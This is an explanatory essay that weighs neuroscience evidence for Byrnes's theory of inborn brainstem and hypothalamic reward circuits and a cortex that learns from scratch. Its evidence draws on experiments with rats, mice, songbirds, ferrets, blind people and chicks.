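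These experiments show that an animal can tell good from bad without a cortex, at least for tastes, play and electrical reward, but an intact animal may still use its cortex for some evaluations. The brainstem alone also isn't enough for every evaluation. In 1986 Grill and colleagues found that rats whose brainstem had been disconnected from the hypothalamus and cortex didn't drink more salt when their bodies ran short of it, as normal rats do. Something above the brainstem must connect the need for salt with its taste. The hypothalamus is an obvious candidate, but this experiment doesn't rule out the cortex.

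### Cells for thirst, hunger and company

Researchers can now switch on one type of cell at a time, which is far more precise than stimulating with an electrode. In 2015 Yuki Oka and colleagues used light to activate a group of cells in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that monitors the blood. Mice that had drunk enough began to drink again within seconds. Activating a second group of cells in the same structure made thirsty mice stop drinking.

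A group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, controls hunger in a similar way. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. In 2015, Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that mice learned to avoid flavors and places they had experienced while these cells were active. The activity is apparently unpleasant in itself, so whatever quiets the cells can serve as a reward. This closely matches the rule that defines reward as a step toward a setpoint.

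Social need may work in the same way. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described cells in the mouse hypothalamus that are active while a mouse is alone and fall quiet when it rejoins other mice. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) lists further studies that link particular cells to air hunger, itch, nausea and isolation. It also cites patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These are individual cases, and they show only that stimulating these regions can trigger a complex emotion. The emotion may also depend on the cortex.

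The animal studies are the best evidence that the hypothalamus and nearby regions contain specific inborn drives. But a mouse that drinks when an experimenter activates its thirst cells doesn't have to interpret a new situation. Byrnes's account also requires that inborn circuits evaluate things the animal has only learned to expect, and an experiment on salt tests this directly.

### A cue for disgusting salt

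Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. When the first lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube squirted 9% salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

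After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected two drugs that make the body behave as if it badly lacks sodium. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the levers appeared again, at first with no squirts. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't rise, and they kept ignoring the third lever.

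More than 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues near the end of the salt lever's appearances, as rats do when something tastes good. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they reacted with pleasure. Several days after they had regained their sodium balance, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

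### Why a stored value cannot explain it

Suppose each salty squirt originally counted as −1 and the lever's stored value had also reached −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a rat that now found salt worth +1 would correct the lever's value as follows.

| Lever appearance | Stored value when the lever appears | Error if salt follows | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 |
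| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This rat would avoid the lever the first time, ignore it the second time and approach it only the third time. In the actual test, no salt followed the lever at first, so a stored value could have risen from −1 toward 0 but never become positive. The real rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste and re-evaluated that taste.

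A world model explains only part of this result. It can predict salt, but the rats remembered salt this strong only as disgusting. Robinson and Berridge note that in other experiments, rats didn't choose an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt in the new state. The rats in this experiment also couldn't have learned from experience that salt is good when the body lacks it, because they had never lacked it before. The result therefore fits the inborn override that Byrnes proposes for salt.

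Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, a cue's pull on the animal is:

pull = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is what the animal learned about the cue, and κ is a number set by the current state of the brain. In the training state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. When r is −1 and nothing follows the cue, raising log κ to 2 makes the pull +1. The formula adds log κ because multiplying −1 by any positive number would leave it negative. But if κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. The rise has to apply only to cues for salt, so the brain still needs a record of what each cue predicts.

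The same paper describes earlier experiments in which rats tasted salt mixed into a sour or bitter liquid. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself, even if they had never tasted salt in that state. The lever result is more striking because the rats' response to the cue went from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### What the salt result shows about location

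The behavior shows that rats have an inborn rule about salt, but not where in the brain the rule is. To find out, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons, in 21 other rats. The combination of salt lever and sodium shortage raised Fos, relative to rats in a normal state, by up to 1,700% in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons.

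Fos also rose by more than 550% in the infralimbic area, part of the prefrontal cortex. It more than tripled in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. The cortex was therefore active at the time, but because Robinson and Berridge didn't switch any region off, their data can't show whether it produced the evaluation, supplied the memory of saltiness or reacted to an evaluation made elsewhere.

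Other work suggests that the evaluation begins low in the brain. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), a shortage of sodium changes how neurons respond to its taste in two regions of the hindbrain, the lowest part of the brainstem. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons' response to salt also depended on the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change the animals' appetite for salt. Dopamine is therefore a poor guide to the whole system, since an animal can apparently seek the salt it needs without a dopamine signal in the nucleus accumbens, where many theories place it.

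### Many cell types below, few above

Counting cell types is a less direct way to look for inborn machinery. In 2023 several teams published atlases that sorted the neurons of the mouse brain into thousands of types by which genes each cell uses. The atlases showed the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, which is part of the basal ganglia and unrelated to the pallium despite its name. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but repeat largely the same types from place to place. Researchers had expected great variety in the cortex, and one earlier estimate put it at as many as 1,000 types.

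Chen and Macosko explain the difference with two scaling laws. In each, the number of cell types T grows with the number of neurons N according to a power k:

T is proportional to Nᵏ

In the learning regions k is well below 1, and in the steering regions it is above 1. If k were 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.6 times as many types. If k were 1.2, it would have 16 times as many. (These two values of k are illustrations.)

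They reason that a general learning method can handle more material if the brain adds copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. An inborn behavior can't be scaled up this way. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in order while it tracks breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. Another reflex needs different inputs, outputs and timing, and so different cells. On this view, evolution could double the size of the cortex in the about 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split, mostly by making more of the same cells.

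The argument explains the atlases well, but it supports the reward claim only indirectly. Swallowing and breathing need specialized cells but aren't rewards. The retina has dozens of cell types and doesn't evaluate anything. The thalamus is among the diverse regions, but Chen and Macosko don't include it in their list of steering structures. A variety of cell types shows that evolution specified many different parts in a region. To find out which of those parts signal that something is good or bad, researchers have to switch them on and off, as they did with the cells for thirst and hunger.

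Chen and Macosko's interpretation is largely Byrnes's, so the paper isn't independent support for him either. They adopt his division into learning and steering subsystems, and they thank him for inspiring the paper, for long discussions and for help with the writing. The cell counts are independent of him, since the atlases came first.

### Songbirds that hear themselves make a mistake

Every generation needs water, food and salt, so evolution could provide a rule for each. But a young male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult tutor, usually his father, and then practices for weeks until he can reproduce it. He gets no food for singing it well. The standard he practices against can't be wholly inborn, because each tutor's song is different.

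Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), tested whether dopamine neurons respond to mistakes in a bird's song. They recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area of 26 finches. While a bird sang, a computer detected one chosen syllable and, a little under half the time, played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, which made the syllable seem wrong to the bird.

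Seventeen of the 125 neurons responded. Their firing fell by 75% on average after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, they fired a burst at the moment when the distortion would have occurred. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent fibers to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that finches need for learning to sing, and 13 of those 14 carried this error signal.

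Ten of the birds heard one syllable distorted often and another rarely. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the prediction error is easy to calculate.

| Syllable distorted | Predicted error when clean | Average rise in firing | Predicted error when distorted | Average fall in firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of the time | +0.49 | 67% | −0.51 | 59% |
| 20% of the time | +0.20 | 22% | −0.80 | 63% |

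The bursts fit the prediction well. The dips hardly differed, but a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, and dopamine neurons also respond only slightly differently to small and large disappointments over food.

When the birds were silent and heard recordings of the same distorted and clean songs, the neurons didn't respond differently to the two, so the snippet was not unpleasant in itself. Murdoch and colleagues (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, report that such noise can even attract finches to a place. They estimate that under 15% of the dopamine neurons in this area project to the song system, and these carry the song error. The finch seems to have at least two separate reward signals, and the same sound can lower one while raising the other.

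### Young finches learning their song

The birds in the 2016 experiment were adults, and a computer caused their mistakes. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X as six young males practiced from day 61 to day 100 after hatching. They used 124 acoustic measurements to calculate how close each rendition of a syllable was to the form the bird eventually settled on, then compared that closeness with that of the previous 11 renditions.

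Dopamine rose after relatively good renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell after relatively bad ones for all 25. It depended on how much better or worse the current rendition was than a weighted average of recent ones, as a prediction error should. Later the same day, the song tended to be closer to the versions that had come with more dopamine. This would be expected if dopamine were teaching the bird, but the researchers say proof will require changing dopamine during particular syllables in young birds.

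Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, also found that dopamine in young finches tracks the quality of each rendition. But they found that nerve fibers from a region that helps produce the song can also trigger dopamine release inside the basal ganglia, through another chemical, acetylcholine, without the midbrain neurons firing. A measurement of dopamine in Area X therefore doesn't reflect the midbrain's signal alone.

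Finches still seem to need dopamine after they have learned their song. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that dopamine bursts move toward the beginning of the song as the bird matures, much as the monkeys' dopamine response moved from the juice to the light. When they suppressed the signal at the beginning of adults' songs, the songs gradually deteriorated.

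### Tracing the error to the pallium

The dopamine neurons in the midbrain need input from other areas to register how a syllable differs from the tutor's song. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) traced one source of this input to a small area of the pallium called AIV, which receives input from several of the pallium's auditory areas and sends fibers to the dopamine neurons.

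The researchers destroyed parts of AIV in 17 young finches that had heard their tutor but hadn't begun to copy him. The eight birds that lost more than half of AIV lost 87% of their ability to imitate, and their songs ended up nearly as unlike the tutor's as the songs of unrelated adults. Damage to a neighboring area in seven other birds had no such effect, and the birds with AIV damage practiced as much as those seven.

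Deafening finches at 75 to 80 days ruined their songs, typically within a week, but removing AIV at that age caused no significant decline in two weeks, so the damage didn't simply make the birds deaf. In singing adults, 7 of 17 AIV neurons known to project to the dopamine area responded to bursts of noise, on average 23 milliseconds after the noise began. The dopamine neurons in the 2016 experiment took 58 milliseconds to go quiet, which is consistent with a signal passing from AIV to the midbrain. Like the dopamine neurons, AIV neurons did not respond to noise that the researchers added to a recording of the bird's song.

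Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019), in *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, checked the connection by stimulating AIV in anesthetized birds. All eight dopamine neurons they tested responded, some by firing more and others by firing less. In one pair of neurons, AIV stimulation excited a small local neuron, which then quieted the dopamine neuron beside it. This arrangement could turn extra AIV activity after a mistake into the dip in dopamine firing that marks something worse than expected.

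Error signals also occur outside the pallium. Chen and colleagues found them in 31 of 128 neurons in the ventral pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, and damage there impaired imitation. Some neurons there responded specifically when an expected distortion didn't occur. This region could supply the expectation that the midbrain compares with the bird's latest syllable. But the ventral pallidum receives fibers from auditory areas of the pallium, so its error signals may have started there.

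Kearney, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Evaluative and Premotor Circuits Enable Vocal Learning in Songbirds*, showed that these inputs can drive learning. They stimulated one of two pathways into the dopamine area whenever a bird sang a syllable in a certain way, and the bird changed that syllable. The two pathways changed the song in opposite directions, and stimulating the fibers from AIV acted as a punishment.

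### A standard the bird has learned

If AIV encodes how far the bird's song is from its tutor's, the pallium supplies something very like the reward signal r. This signal isn't a forecast of food, and the song remains worth copying when no food arrives. The case therefore fits badly with the usual defense of an inborn reward function, which is that any learned reward is a critic's forecast of some older reward.

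*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) proposes how the pallium could build such a signal without a teacher. In its computer model, a circuit in the auditory pallium receives the sound of the tutor's song along with timing signals from the song-producing system, and gradually learns to cancel the expected sound. For example, if one moment of the tutor's song activates two inputs at strengths 3 and 1, the circuit learns to subtract 3 and 1, leaving no activity. If the young bird's own song later activates those inputs at 2 and 2 at that moment, the remainders of −1 and 1 mark the mistake.

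Gong and colleagues tried four versions of the circuit. The one that learned through its inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches that heard noise over their songs or had gone deaf. Its error signal was also good enough to train a simple artificial learner to copy real songs. The model shows that one process could both memorize a standard and measure departures from it, though nobody has yet observed this in a young bird's pallium.

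Byrnes has a good reply, because his explanation of imprinting in goslings already includes a learned template with an inborn use. A finch could likewise learn what its tutor sounds like, while inborn wiring from AIV to the midbrain makes a match rewarding. But Byrnes's model uses a detector in the steering subsystem to train the template, whereas the template in the model by Gong and colleagues trains itself on any song it receives.

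Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, below the pallium, seem to determine which song a young finch learns. In 2018 Masashi Tanaka, Richard Mooney and colleagues studied such neurons in the periaqueductal gray, which send fibers to HVC, a song area of the pallium. The neurons responded when a live tutor sang to a young finch, and blocking their signal during lessons prevented the bird from copying the song. Finches normally learn poorly from a loudspeaker, but stimulating the fibers while a loudspeaker played a song was enough to make them copy it. The midbrain apparently signals which song to learn, and the pallium then stores that song and compares the bird's own singing with it.

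The division between learned standard and inborn selection may not match the anatomy exactly. In 2016, Makoto Araki and colleagues found that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches copied their foster parents' syllables but left the gaps typical of zebra finch song between them. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory pallium that respond to these gaps, and concluded that this timing code is inborn. If so, part of the inborn standard is in the pallium.

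### How the mammalian cortex affects dopamine neurons

The mammalian cortex also sends fibers to the dopamine area. Chen and colleagues point out that these fibers, like those from AIV, can excite local neurons that quiet the dopamine cells. In 2011 Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues damaged the orbitofrontal cortex of rats and found that dopamine neurons no longer signaled prediction errors properly. Their modeling suggested that the rats had lost information about which stage of the task they were in, rather than the ability to tell a large reward from a small one.

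Clara Starkweather, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the medial prefrontal cortex in 2018. Switching off this region in mice made little difference to their dopamine signals when a reward was certain, but changed the signals when the reward sometimes failed to come and the mice had to infer from the passing time whether it still would.

These results fit Byrnes's division much better than the birdsong results do. When an animal works out which situation it is in, its forecast, V, changes, and that changes the dopamine signal even if r comes from somewhere else. Among the mammal results, the human experiments in which an arbitrary image became a reward because it was the goal are harder to fit. They resemble the finch's song in that the learner acquired the standard recently, but nobody has traced the human signal from neuron to neuron.

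### Other readings of dopamine

Much of the research so far treats dopamine as a prediction error signal, an interpretation Berridge has disputed for decades. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence and ran their own tests on dopamine-depleted animals in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, and concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor reward learning. On their view, it makes a reward or its cue attractive, so that the animal wants it. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they attribute pleasure to smaller systems that don't depend on dopamine.

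One of the brain's pleasure systems is in the nucleus accumbens, where certain chemicals can increase the pleasure of a sweet taste. Byrnes counts most of the striatum, which includes the accumbens, as part of the brain's learning system. If the accumbens contains an inborn pleasure circuit, his boundary between the inborn and learning parts of the brain needs another exception. The claim that dopamine has no part in learning is hard to reconcile with optogenetic experiments in which dopamine bursts caused rats to learn.

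In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to search its memory for the cause. The animal would learn by looking back from a reward to the cue before it, instead of predicting the reward from the cue and correcting the error. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. Their dopamine response to the sugar grew with repetition, as the theory predicted. A simple prediction-error model does not explain this growth. Defenders of prediction errors have since replied that a model with a better description of the task can explain much of the same data.

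In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported another kind of signal in mice trained to move left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the rear of the striatum reflected how unexpected the movement was in that situation, whether or not it brought a reward. This signal strengthens whatever the animal often does, so it could build habits without information about value. It may also help explain why the people who learned from goal images and points tended to repeat earlier responses whatever the result. *Neural correlates of vocal initiation in the VTA/SNc* (2021) investigates whether midbrain dopamine neurons in young finches help start a song, a role a pure error signal wouldn't have.

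All of these theories still require something inborn. Under Jeong's rule, the brain has to treat sugar as important before the animal has learned anything about it. A signal that strengthens frequent movements doesn't determine which movements the animal makes often in the first place. But the theories weaken any argument that infers a reward function directly from a dopamine recording, including some of the arguments from birdsong.

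### The version of the claim that survives

In finches, the pallium appears to measure how good a song is, so structures below the cortex probably don't evaluate everything a finch finds rewarding. There is strong evidence, though, that these structures contain inborn rules about tastes and bodily needs, and that the rules can apply to things the animal has only learned to expect. In finches, the structures also seem to help select which further standard the animal learns to judge by. Someone who copied this arrangement in a machine would have to design both the fixed rules and the process that lets a learned standard serve as a reward.

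The salt experiment could settle much of what remains open in mammals. Researchers could train rats with an intact cortex, deplete their sodium, and use light to silence the orbitofrontal and infralimbic areas only during the salt lever's first appearance. In other rats, they could silence the brainstem and hypothalamic cells that respond to low sodium.

| Result on the lever's first appearance | What it would suggest |
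|---|---|
| Rats approach with the cortical areas silenced, but not with the sodium cells silenced | The verdict comes from below and doesn't need these cortical areas |
| Rats ignore the lever in both cases | The cortex supplies the prediction of salt, the verdict or both |
| Rats avoid the lever only with the cortical areas silenced | The flip depends on these areas, and the sodium cells aren't essential to it |

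The second result would need a follow-up experiment that puts salt water on the rat's tongue while the same cortical areas are silent. If the rat licked its paws, that would mean it could still evaluate salt and had lost only the ability to predict it.

Researchers could test this in finches by silencing AIV, part of the pallium, on some practice days but not others, while recording the dopamine neurons throughout. If the neurons' error signal vanished whenever AIV was silenced, the pallium would be its source. Researchers could then raise young birds without the midbrain signal that marks a tutor's song and look for error responses in AIV. If AIV still learned a standard from whatever sounds the bird heard, the pallium would be able to build a reward function with much less inborn guidance than Byrnes's account assumes.

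## Whether the cortex and the bird pallium are general learners

Byrnes thinks that everything useful the cortex does in mammals and the pallium does in birds is learned within one lifetime. For example, a young zebra finch has to hear its tutor before its pallium can store the song. Much of his account depends on this claim, because if the cortex contained ready-made concepts, the genome could connect inborn drives to them directly.

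### What the claim allows

Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) counts a structure as learning from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance. Genes can still set the learning rules, the wiring plan, and how fast each area learns at each age. Byrnes would accept a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places. He rules out only connections that do something useful before any learning, such as recognizing a face.

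People often combine this claim with two others. One is uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs much the same algorithm. The other, which matters most for building AGI, is generality, the idea that the algorithm can learn almost anything if it gets the right input. A brain could learn from scratch without either property. For example, it might have a learner that starts out blank but can only learn faces.

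Fast learning doesn't show that a system started with inborn content. In this invented example, three networks learn to sort pictures into ten kinds, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Before any pictures | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections, no special layout | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Random connections in a layout suited to images | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| Same layout, connections copied from a trained network | 85% | 92% | 98% |

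Only the last network starts out partly trained. The middle one learns quickly because its layout favors patterns among neighboring pixels, as in convolutional networks for images, but it still starts at chance. To refute Byrnes, a biologist would have to find something like the 85% in the first column.

### Byrnes's and Cannell's reasons

Byrnes has spent years trying to explain facts about the brain and behavior while assuming that the cortex learns from scratch. He expected a false assumption to lead quickly to a dead end, but he kept finding explanations he liked. This is the reason that persuades him most. It is some evidence for the theory, but other people will find it hard to weigh because Byrnes chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

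Byrnes's evidence from newborns is easier to check. If the cortex is useless at first, as he claims, other structures must produce whatever useful behavior a newborn shows. He cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the human cortex doesn't control eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. This fits his claim, but an area that doesn't yet control movement could still be processing sights or sounds usefully.

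Studies of infants are also easy to misread. Two well-regarded books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, an infant has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

A more technical argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many different combinations so that later cells can pick out the useful ones. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Storing even one bit of wiring information per cell would take about 6 gigabytes, roughly eight times the capacity of the human genome. Byrnes concludes that the fine wiring is random, in which case the cells that receive the mixed signals have to learn what those signals mean. In support of this, genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. The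 argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have granule cells. A commenter on Byrnes's post also pointed out that connections from these cells to the layers above are not random in adult animals.

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) argues that the brain starts with a rough architecture, an initial measure of what is good, and a general learning algorithm, and learns everything else. Cannell contrasts this with the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of evolved programs for tasks such as recognizing faces and choosing mates.

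Nearly everyone's brain does the same jobs in the same places, an old observation that Cannell admitted seems to favor specialized inborn modules over a general learner. But a general learner would end up with a similar map, because fibers from the eyes also arrive in the same place in nearly everyone. Cannell also cited the success of artificial networks with simple learning rules, some of which develop features like those in the visual cortex. Many different algorithms produce such features when they train on natural images, which shows that the features can be learned but not that animals learn them.

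### Evidence from rewired and blind brains

Much of the cortex has six layers, with similar connections from one area to the next, and atlases show largely the same cell types across areas. Byrnes adds that the six-layered cortex blends gradually into older parts with three layers. He would expect this gradual change if all of it ran versions of one algorithm, because two unrelated algorithms have no useful halfway points. He sees no way for uniform tissue to do jobs as different as vision and language unless it learned them. But similar tissue can hold different contents from the start, just as two identical memory chips can leave a factory with different programs on them.

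Experiments that change an area's input are more informative. Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that fibers from the eyes grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which then relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that neurons in the auditory cortex had come to respond to edges at particular angles and were arranged by preferred angle, as in visual cortex, though less neatly.

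Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could use this tissue to see. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights that the normal side could detect. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

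The ferret experiment shows that input strongly influences what an area of cortex does. The poorer results could mean that auditory cortex has some inborn specialization for sound or, as Cannell suggested, that the surgery was crude. The experiment also switched an area between two senses that pose similar problems, since both involve finding patterns across an ordered sheet of receptors, so it provides little evidence about whether the same tissue could learn to plan.

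People blind from an early age provide evidence of a larger change. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activated the visual cortex in these people. The activity might have been a side effect, so in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses during reading. The blind readers made more mistakes, while pulses to the same area didn't impair touch in sighted people. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two blind men who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Recordings with echoes activated the men's visual cortex more than recordings with the echoes removed, but their auditory cortex responded equally to both.

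In 2023, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed the usual reading of such studies. They argued that the brain strengthens weak abilities an area already has rather than giving it new ones. Even in sighted people, visual cortex has some connections with areas for touch and hearing, so losing sight may only make those connections more influential.

Reading is a useful test, because writing is too recent for evolution to have built a module for it. Literate people nevertheless develop an area for recognizing written words at about the same place in the left hemisphere, and people blind from birth use the same place for Braille. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scans of children at age 5, before they could read, and again at 8. The connections of each child's cortex at 5 predicted where the reading area would appear. This is close to Byrnes's account, in which the wiring plan determines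 where a skill will develop and the skill itself is learned from experience. It is also compatible with Makin and Krakauer's view, since the area may have been good at recognizing fine shapes before the children learned to read.

### Birds as a second case

All these results come from mammals with the same kind of cortex, so a general learner might depend on that structure. Birds offer a way to check, because their lineage separated from that of mammals about 320 million years ago.

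The largest part of a bird's pallium, the dorsal ventricular ridge, bulges up into one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces. The hyperpallium, which lies above it, develops from the same part of the embryo as the mammalian cortex. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists a century ago took the bird pallium's lack of layers as a sign that birds act mainly by reflex.

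*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) describes ravens that turn down a small reward to keep a tool they will need the next day. The paper also cites reviews that compared crows, parrots and primates across many kinds of task and found similar abilities, which suggests general intelligence rather than a few specialized skills. Even pigeons can learn to tell correctly spelled four-letter English words from misspelled ones, a task evolution can't have prepared them for. But pigeons need more practice than crows and apply what they learn less widely, so having a pallium doesn't by itself make a bird a good general learner.

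Crows and parrots do this with brains of 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee, partly because their neurons are packed closely together. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The difference can be larger in the pallium, where a rook has three times as many neurons as a marmoset, whose brain weighs the same.

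Neuron density doesn't explain everything. A raven has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium and a kea, a New Zealand parrot, has 1.28 billion, while a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose therefore emphasize neurons outside sensory and motor areas. Crows have about twice as many of these as ostriches, even though ostrich brains are 2.5 times larger.

These counts are a better guide than the volumes Byrnes uses. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning system, based on the telencephalon's share of brain volume, which ranges from 22% in frogs to 87% in humans. The ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show that the enlarged part learns from scratch, because an animal with many inborn modules would also need a large forebrain.

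### Similar circuits, separate histories

The bird pallium is more orderly than anatomists had thought. In 2020 Martin Stacho, Güntürkün and colleagues traced nerve fibers in pigeons and barn owls. They found that in areas for vision, hearing and touch, fibers run in two directions at right angles, forming repeated columns crossed by long-distance connections, much as in mammalian cortex (Güntürkün, von Eugen and colleagues, 2021, *Avian pallial circuits and cognition*).

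The pattern of layers and columns is limited to the sensory areas. A region at the back of the pallium has a role similar to that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, and its neurons represent remembered items, numbers and abstract rules, yet it has no layers or columns. Complex thought therefore doesn't require six layers, at least in birds. The finding also weakens the idea that the pallium is uniform, if that means the same visible circuit repeats throughout it, though areas with different layouts could still use similar learning rules.

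Biologists disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited their shared circuits from a common ancestor. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the ridge in birds has connections like those of the neocortex and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuits. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, which suggested that they evolved separately.

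Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos at different ages and compared their development with that of neurons in mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory signals pass through a chain of three kinds of neuron. The first receives input from the thalamus, the second combines it with other signals, and the third sends the result out of the pallium. But the chain develops differently in each animal. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in mouse cortex are the ones that combine signals, whereas many of the last to form in the chick's ridge are not part of the circuit.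 The researchers conclude that the circuits evolved separately and converged.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds have most of the same types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other cells, as the other animals, but most excitatory neurons, which carry signals onward, have diverged outside the hippocampus. In chickens, two regions that start far apart in the embryo come to use similar genes late in development. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, trained neural networks to recognize the stretches of DNA that control each cell type. Neurons in the mesopallium, part of the bird pallium, closely resembled those in the deep layers of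 mammalian cortex, so birds and mammals probably inherited some features of the pallium from a common ancestor.

Specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. In Quanta Magazine, Maria Tosches favors Puelles's view, Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick, mouse and gecko study, says both were right.

If birds and mammals separately evolved similar circuits from different cells, the useful part is probably the pattern of connections and what it computes. An engineer copying the brain may then not need to reproduce every detail of a mammalian neuron. But this doesn't show that the circuits start out blank. Evolution could also have converged on similar inborn feature detectors, because crows and monkeys have to detect the same edges and sounds.

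### What a chick knows when it hatches

Chicks can walk and see within hours of hatching, so researchers can control nearly everything the chicks experience. They also imprint, as goslings do. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, looking at a conspicuous object for 15 minutes is enough to make a chick prefer it.

The memory seems to be stored in the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a part of the pallium that *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* puts at about 3% of the telencephalon's volume. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Brian McCabe and Mark Johnson found that destroying the IMM made chicks that had imprinted on a red box lose their preference for it. Chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, still preferred the fowl after the same damage.

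Chicks kept in the dark, which had seen neither object, also came to prefer the fowl if they had some general stimulation, so the surviving preference was not a memory of training. McCabe's *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) notes that gentle handling is enough. Chicks are therefore drawn to the head and neck of a hen-like animal before they have seen one, and separately learn what their own mother looks like. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* reports that they also have inborn preferences for the color red and for objects that move by themselves.

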